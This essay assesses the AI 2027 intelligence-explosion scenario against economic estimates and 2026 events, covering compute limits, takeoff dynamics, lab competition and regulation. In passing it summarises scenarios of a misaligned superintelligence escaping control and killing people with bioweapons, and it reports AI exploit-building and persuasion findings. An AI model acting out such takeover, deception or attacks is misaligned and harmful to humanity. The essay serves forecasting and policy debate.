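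Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If labs can easily substitute one for the other, they should have bought much more compute per employee. If they need both in fixed proportions, compute per employee should have barely changed. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In the formula above, r equals 1 − 1/σ, so a σ above 1 means r is positive and labour can replace compute fairly well.

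Whitfill and Wu first measured compute as the number of calculations a lab can run. They estimated σ at 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6. With equal shares for labour and compute, 100 times the labour would then produce about 35 times the output.

That calculation assumes that experiments stay the same size. But small tests can mislead, so labs may need to test ideas on models nearly as big as their best. As those models grew, each such test required more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, counting how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run, and found a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more large experiments.

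Under the first answer, an explosion driven by software alone is possible. Under the second, such an explosion would require discoveries to get easier as the field advances, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Both estimates are shaky because the authors had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would matter little if the true one were constant, but changes in it could distort both results. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong", because their assumption holds the number of large experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's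 research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but that would make experiment compute nine times training compute, rather than a third of it.

Whitfill and Wu say that their results were qualitatively similar in every check they ran. Most were, including those from a check that used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the optimistic σ of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 under which compute eventually stops an explosion. Labour could still raise research output roughly 300-fold before the ceiling, again assuming equal shares, so the practical difference is smaller than the theoretical one.

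A year later the two economists joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the 2025 findings inconclusive. The study therefore doesn't settle whether compute is a weak limit, which would support *AI 2027*, or a strong one, which would support its critics. The result depends on how large an experiment must be for a lab to learn something about its best model, and people who run such experiments should know this better than economists do. Cunningham and colleagues are still asking labs to publish the relevant figures.

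### Harder discoveries and the length of each round

Even if labour could replace compute perfectly, the difficulty of making discoveries might grow faster than AI's ability to make them. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this by how many times the value of an AI's research labour doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If it doubles more than once, each round of improvement is faster than the last. Their median estimate is four doublings. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoffs, had a best guess of two in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2.

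Most of this disagreement is about what to count. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute a newer method needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to count new abilities that the old method might never have reached with any amount of compute. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who they say could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. The point is reasonable, but nobody has a good way to quantify it. Four is the most aggressive of the estimates.

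Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking for one figure that labs could measure, the increase in AI research productivity when a model gains one point on Epoch AI's index of test scores. They calculate that if each point raised productivity by at least 15%, progress would keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

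The 9% figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's trial showed that such reports can be badly wrong. The figure is also consistent with METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, because Anthropic kept adding staff and chips, so its progress could accelerate before AI alone was enough to sustain that acceleration.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that the gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. Its evidence on compute is mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates cheaper AI labour from more capable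 AI labour, but it leaves limits on training and experiment compute for later work, so it can't resolve the critics' objection about compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stall. For example, if the software that runs a lab's chips uses them at 50% efficiency, AI can at best double that. A lab could make astonishing progress on problems of this kind for several months, after which further progress would again depend on the parts of the work that AI hadn't improved.

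The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even growth faster than exponential can't reach infinity in a finite time if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however large the improvement in each round. An AI might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord thinks the quick improvements would soon run out unless the slow ones were also made.

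He instead expects an explosion in which growth speeds up as AI replaces people in the loop, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and then levels off.

The minimum time needed to produce each new model is a good reason to distrust any forecast in which AI's abilities become infinite on a particular date, as they did in the original *AI 2027* timelines model. It is a weaker objection to the scenario's account of rapid progress. If each model took at least a month to produce and was twice as capable as the one before, a year could still bring a 4,096-fold improvement. Ord suggests that governments might require labs to report how long each new model takes to produce, from which outsiders could learn a lot about how fast a takeoff could be.

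### Chips, power and robots

Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed after March 2027, so a shortage of new chips couldn't slow that part of their forecast much, though it could delay the start. They projected that OpenBrain would have computing power equal to about ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2027. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so ten million would need 7 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, but companies would still have to manufacture them and build the power supply.

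Once OpenBrain had such a stock, it would need only a small part to replace its researchers. The authors assign 5% to running 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, leaving the rest for experiments, training and customers.

Chip production is still growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. In "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 1.3 doublings a year. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings.

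*AI 2027* attributes half of AI progress to compute. If that is right, halving compute's growth rate would slow overall progress by about a quarter, as long as algorithms kept improving at the same pace. But algorithmic progress might slow too, because Cunningham and colleagues note that it has historically depended on increasing amounts of compute. They also warn that shortages of electricity or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could limit compute growth. So far, though, Anthropic's models have improved faster while growth in chip sales has slowed.

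Turning a smarter AI into physical power is a separate problem, and it is the most speculative part of *AI 2027*. In the 2028 part of the race ending, superhuman AIs design robots very quickly but have to wait for machines and materials. According to the scenario, America makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts buying and converting factories, and expects output to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year. *AI 2027* treats production as the bottleneck, but assumes that money, superhuman planning and a friendly government would overcome it within months.

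Forethought has argued separately for an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. It expects AI to start by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that need no people could then double in number about once a year, and faster as the technology improved. At one doubling a year, a tenfold increase would take over three years. Forethought takes explosive growth seriously but still expects a slower start than *AI 2027* does, partly because *AI 2027* starts with converting existing car factories, which is quicker than building new ones.

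Physical experiments could also slow a takeoff. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make progress by testing ideas. Smarter agents choose better ideas but can't run each test any faster. An agent that always chose the best idea needed about 95 times as long in a physical setting as in a digital one. This result largely reflects Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long. The agents also couldn't invent quicker tests, which scientists sometimes do.

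The simulation is more useful for showing a limit on how much good judgement can speed up research. An agent that always picks the best idea can be at most ten times as fast as one that deliberately picks it a tenth of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. In Luuk's simple setting, that could be true only if even the best researchers deliberately picked the right experiment no more than once in a thousand tries. Real research is messier than this, but their estimate is still bold.

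Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, where tests on living things can take months or years. Drug research might make a person too pessimistic about experiments, just as years among programmers might make a person too optimistic about software. But Luuk accepts that purely digital work can go much faster, and software research is mostly digital. His argument is therefore stronger against a sudden robot economy than against a sudden improvement in AI.

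Slow physical production also wouldn't make a misaligned superintelligence harmless. The AI in the race ending kills people with biological weapons, which require far less industry than an army of robots. It would need robots mainly to keep power stations and data centres running afterwards. Physical limits could therefore give people a few more years in which the AI still needed them, but this would help only if people noticed the danger in time.

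### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Ege Erdil has argued for years that compute and data will hold back an intelligence explosion. He and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work, because research accounts for only about 20% of the growth in workers' productivity. They also thought that an explosion driven by software would soon stall, after improving efficiency less than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in April 2025 that ordinary work might well supply most of the value in the end, but that automated research would produce huge new abilities first.

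Erdil and Kokotajlo met again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they mainly disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

Erdil explained that most of the gap comes from disagreement over whether better AIs, working with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data, could keep improving themselves by many factors of ten. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks labs are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data models need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

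Neither man thinks the difference is very large. They agree that even a 20% chance is enough to require a plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty on superintelligence. They disagree more about whether powerful AIs would treat people well, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, takes limits on compute more seriously than Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. This doesn't fit the usual accusation that working at a lab leads people to play down such limits. Erdil held his views before he joined DeepMind and has kept them since.

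Erdil also has a business interest in AI. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that helps to train coding agents. 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026) reported in *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* that the company's long-term aim is to automate all valuable work in the economy, and that Patel is among its investors. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to 新浪网 (Sina, 2026) in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购*.

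A founder normally profits from such a deal, and a pause in AI development would hurt both Erdil's old business and his new employer. Erdil therefore has a reason to think a pause premature, just as Kokotajlo's career gives him reasons to think the danger urgent, but neither man's interests are evidence about how large an experiment has to be.

Their forecasts for 2027 will be easier to check than their motives. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

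## How governments, courts and competitors have acted

Institutions such as hospitals, regulators, courts and rival companies can slow AI down, as can physical limits like chips and factories. Critics say former insiders forget about the institutions most of all. By December 2026 enough had happened to compare the scenarios with what these institutions did.

### The case that institutions set the pace

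*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest general case for outside limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, though neither was a response to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will depend on the institutions that adopt it, not that it is unimportant.

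"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of such decisions through society, which may require new laws and ways of organising work. A breakthrough in invention doesn't speed up the later stages.

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

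Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models fail in ways their makers don't expect. A sepsis detection tool from the company Epic did well in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

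Caution also slows learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI research speeds up without limit, because they think benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not developing it. They restated this in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. People also have many chances to intervene between a new ability and its effects.

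They also pointed to Kokotajlo's record. They wrote that his 2021 predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even about the direction, as he conceded in a podcast discussion with one of them. This is good evidence that he judges technology better than he judges institutions, though this was already true before he joined OpenAI.

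In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain more broadly that "speculative non-fiction" on AGI treats it as something that will dissolve human institutions. This complaint fits *AI 2027* only loosely, since the President and Congress still exist in its 2027 but act late or let OpenBrain carry on.

### The reply, and how both sides have fared

Kokotajlo's team disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Against the first, that AI will spread slowly, the team argued that the pair were looking at the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users set the pace and cautious ones matter less. Hospitals took years to buy prediction software, but a study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it.

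*AI 2027* needs only the labs, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. Labs face little regulation and know how to use their own models. The AI Futures Project noted that the Defense Department had just signed $800 million of contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, a step *AI 2027* had forecast for late 2026. The group also disputed the lesson drawn from self-driving cars, arguing that their two decades of development may reflect how much data AI has needed so far. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and future AI may also need less data.

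Narayanan and Kapoor replied that having access to AI is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Most doctors in one survey said they used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% asked AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

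Both sides may be right about the places they describe. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a tool, but a lab can use a new model for research as soon as training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between developing AI and deploying it, which almost disappears inside a lab because the developer is also the first and heaviest user. No regulator approves that use the way the Food and Drug Administration approves a medical device. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledged this in a footnote, saying they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

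In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. This counts against the September 2025 judgement, although people still direct the research.

Narayanan has since responded to figures that Anthropic published about how much of its work AI does. He lists steps from handing AI a task, through automating whole processes and making faster progress, to recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, and warns that reaching one doesn't mean reaching the next. His precedent is programming, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between well-defined tasks, and he thinks this human bottleneck is good for safety.

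If METR is right, though, Anthropic has already sped up progress without automating the whole process, so the steps may not come in his order. Narayanan now also calls a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, a better target for regulation than compute. This is a significant addition to his earlier argument that policy should concentrate on how people use AI.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors may not think that giving money is against their interests, so the study doesn't exactly test the prediction, but human experts no longer look close to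 the limit of persuasiveness.

Narayanan and Kapoor were more accurate when they warned that test scores exaggerate how useful AI is at work. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with about the same information a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that no model could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short in designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

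So far the labs have moved about as fast as Kokotajlo's team expected, and much of the rest of the economy has moved more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Their remaining disagreement is whether a very capable AI could do great harm before hospitals and law firms adopt it. In *AI 2027*, it can do so once OpenBrain, the White House and the armed forces have adopted it.

### How far ahead the leading lab is

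AI 2027 placed OpenBrain's rivals "3–9 months behind". Its authors have since accepted that the top American companies were within about two months of each other in 2025. The gaps were still small in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch AI's index of test scores, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166.

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows how quickly others can follow. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. At that rate, Google's three-point gap equaled about six weeks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI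 models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for cybersecurity.

| Who trails the leaders | When | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (Chinese) | On release, 4 November | 64 days |
| The same model | 3 December | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 3 December | 177 days |
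| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity (Chinese) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The answer depends heavily on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot first offered the model to customers in October, it ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and above GPT-6 Astra on another index from the company whose scores Raschka used.

The order of the labs also changes quickly. In March, Lambert (2026) saw two or perhaps three labs consolidating their hold on the best models (*Lossy self-improvement*). Google's best model in early September was 12 points behind the October leaders, but a month later Google was almost level. In November Anthropic moved ahead again when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That was five points above OpenAI's best score in October, a lead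 of about two and a half months at the same rate. This lead is near the bottom of the scenario's range, but in the scenario OpenBrain holds its lead for years.

These figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and in *AI 2027* the most important models are private. A lab could be six months ahead internally without any of these measures showing it. Still, the public models would look this similar by accident only if several labs were hiding very different amounts of progress.

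China's position matches the scenario more closely than the American labs' positions do. In the scenario, DeepCent trails by about six months for much of 2026, and estimates of the real gap range from two to seven months. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72% to the United States. A Chinese lab can therefore release a model nearly as good as the American ones but be unable to run as many copies of it, which matters a great deal if the copies are doing AI research.

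*AI 2027* exaggerates the leading company's advantage over its American rivals, as critics have said, but a closer race would be no less dangerous. If OpenBrain had two competitors six weeks behind it, it would have lost its lead almost at once by freezing Agent-4, and a committee that controlled only OpenBrain could not have slowed the whole industry. That would have required the government to restrain every lab, or the labs to agree among themselves to slow down.

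### What the Mythos release showed about secrecy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack into software. It gave selected organisations access through a programme named Project Glasswing so that they could secure their systems. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much more useful for finding flaws.

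OpenBrain gives a similar reason for withholding Agent-2. But Anthropic announced its model and let outsiders use it, whereas hardly anyone outside OpenBrain knows what Agent-2 can do. Anthropic also changed course quickly, releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

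The episode took about two months. It looks more like the story's account of Agent-1, which OpenBrain uses in-house for a while and then sells, than its account of Agent-2. A company that depends on customers and investors has strong reasons to sell its best model once it can do so with some protection.

Competitors soon caught up with the restricted Mythos Preview, which had scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171, and GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had reached 160. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. In a controlled experiment, GLM-5.3 also built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users to identify the weaknesses they repaired. Restricting Mythos probably gave defenders a few months to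 prepare, but it couldn't keep such abilities from others for long.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model it had announced, is weak evidence about models that labs don't announce. The public has no list of those models, so the Mythos case can't refute the prediction that labs will use their best systems privately. It does show that safety concerns, publicity and sales can all affect the same decision, and that labs don't automatically choose the most secretive option.

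### Which government and court actions changed anything

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the clearest example of a government changing what a lab can do. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese labs had used data centres in other countries to run Nvidia chips they couldn't import.

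According to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026), Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. A delay that long would affect the race far more than most of the events in this section. But the rule restrains only the American labs' foreign competitors. In *AI 2027* too, the US government intervenes most readily when that protects OpenBrain's lead.

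California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. *AI 2027* contains nothing quite like these duties, and they make the secrecy it describes around Agent-2 a little harder to imagine. But the law doesn't forbid labs to train a model or use one for research.

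Opponents have also sued the labs, for contradictory reasons. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal (November 2026).

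Neither suit has yet stopped a lab from training a model, because a complaint binds nobody until a judge rules on it. Even before a ruling, the first suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about slowing down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for such talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

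The scenarios largely leave out this obstacle. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals can simply accept a merger under pressure from the president. In reality, customers sued because executives had merely said in public that they favoured slowing down.

Congress has so far mostly considered proposals. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws. According to The Next Web (October 2026), safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

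The draft changes nothing by itself, but it shows that Anthropic's staff had thought about Congress, state governments and judges, and had tried to shape what each could do to the company. Because Anthropic lobbies outside institutions, a critic has better grounds for saying that labs try to keep these institutions' power over AI narrow than for saying that insiders forget about them.

International action has been weaker still. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web (November 2026), the agreement has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory could keep its promises while developing AI as fast as before. The United States,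 China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Governments, courts and competitors have therefore been more active than in the story, where Congress issues its first subpoenas in October 2027, but they have put few hard limits on the American labs. AI 2027 predicted that Congress and the courts would do little to restrain the labs, and so far that has been right. This is only weak evidence for the rest of the plot, because the story's most important political decisions come in 2027, after AI has become much more alarming. Governments might restrict a system like Agent-4 even though they tolerated the models of 2026.

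### What policymakers took from the scenarios

JD Vance is the best-documented reader of these scenarios in government. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that he worried about such things and that China might not pause if America did.

SE Gyges suggests that the scenario caused this, but readers are divided. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance had already told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. If anything, he sounded more worried in May. One interview isn't enough to show that the scenario changed his mind in either direction, and Axios does not connect his reading of it to any policy.

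Readers can find support in *AI 2027* for both caution and racing. In the race ending, leaders who keep citing China as a reason to continue lose control of their own AI and nearly everyone dies, which is a reason not to race. In the slowdown ending, the United States survives by concentrating its computing power in one company and staying ahead of China, so a hawkish reader could conclude that safety depends on a large lead. Both endings also follow from China's theft of Agent-2, which makes tighter security look more urgent than diplomacy.

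Aschenbrenner openly called for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. Gideon Futerman criticised this in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that presenting AI as a national security issue is dangerous in itself, because it moves authority from scientists to security officials, who tend to ask how their own country can win, and because it makes a threat to all of humanity harder to discuss with a rival. Futerman also thought Aschenbrenner dismissed a moratorium without seriously considering it.

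Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead can spend time on safety and offer its rivals a share of the benefits from a position of strength. This depends on a long enough lead. If Chinese labs are only a few months behind, America may face the hostility of a race without gaining much time. If tighter chip controls widen the gap, his argument becomes stronger, but a treaty may become harder to reach.

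In November 2024, five months after Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The recommendation clearly resembles the government project he described. But plenty of people in Washington already believed in a technological race with China, and the United States had restricted chip exports since 2022. Without testimony or documents from the people who made these decisions, the timing shows only that his essay suited ideas that were already popular there.

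*AI 2040: Plan A* removed much of the ambiguity in *AI 2027* by calling for a verified slowdown by both countries. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. The authors knew they were addressing a gridlocked Congress and an administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo thought it was still worth recommending what would be good, even if they probably wouldn't listen.

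People who want AI to advance as fast as possible objected to the idea that AI will destroy humanity without the plan. Semafor's columnist instead criticized the plan's politics, which he compared to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside self-interest and greed. He also pointed out that the plan still allows enough AI progress for unprecedented economic growth, and thought a more hopeful message might persuade more people than fear had.

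The authors again wrote more about how to inspect a data centre than about why a president would agree to it, which is close to the usual criticism of former insiders. They did at least make governments responsible for the outcome. In the first five months after they published the plan, China's government talked about setting up a global organisation for AI cooperation, the US government tightened its chip rules, and neither country signed the Paris Call. In the scenario, the two governments don't reach their deal until 2029.
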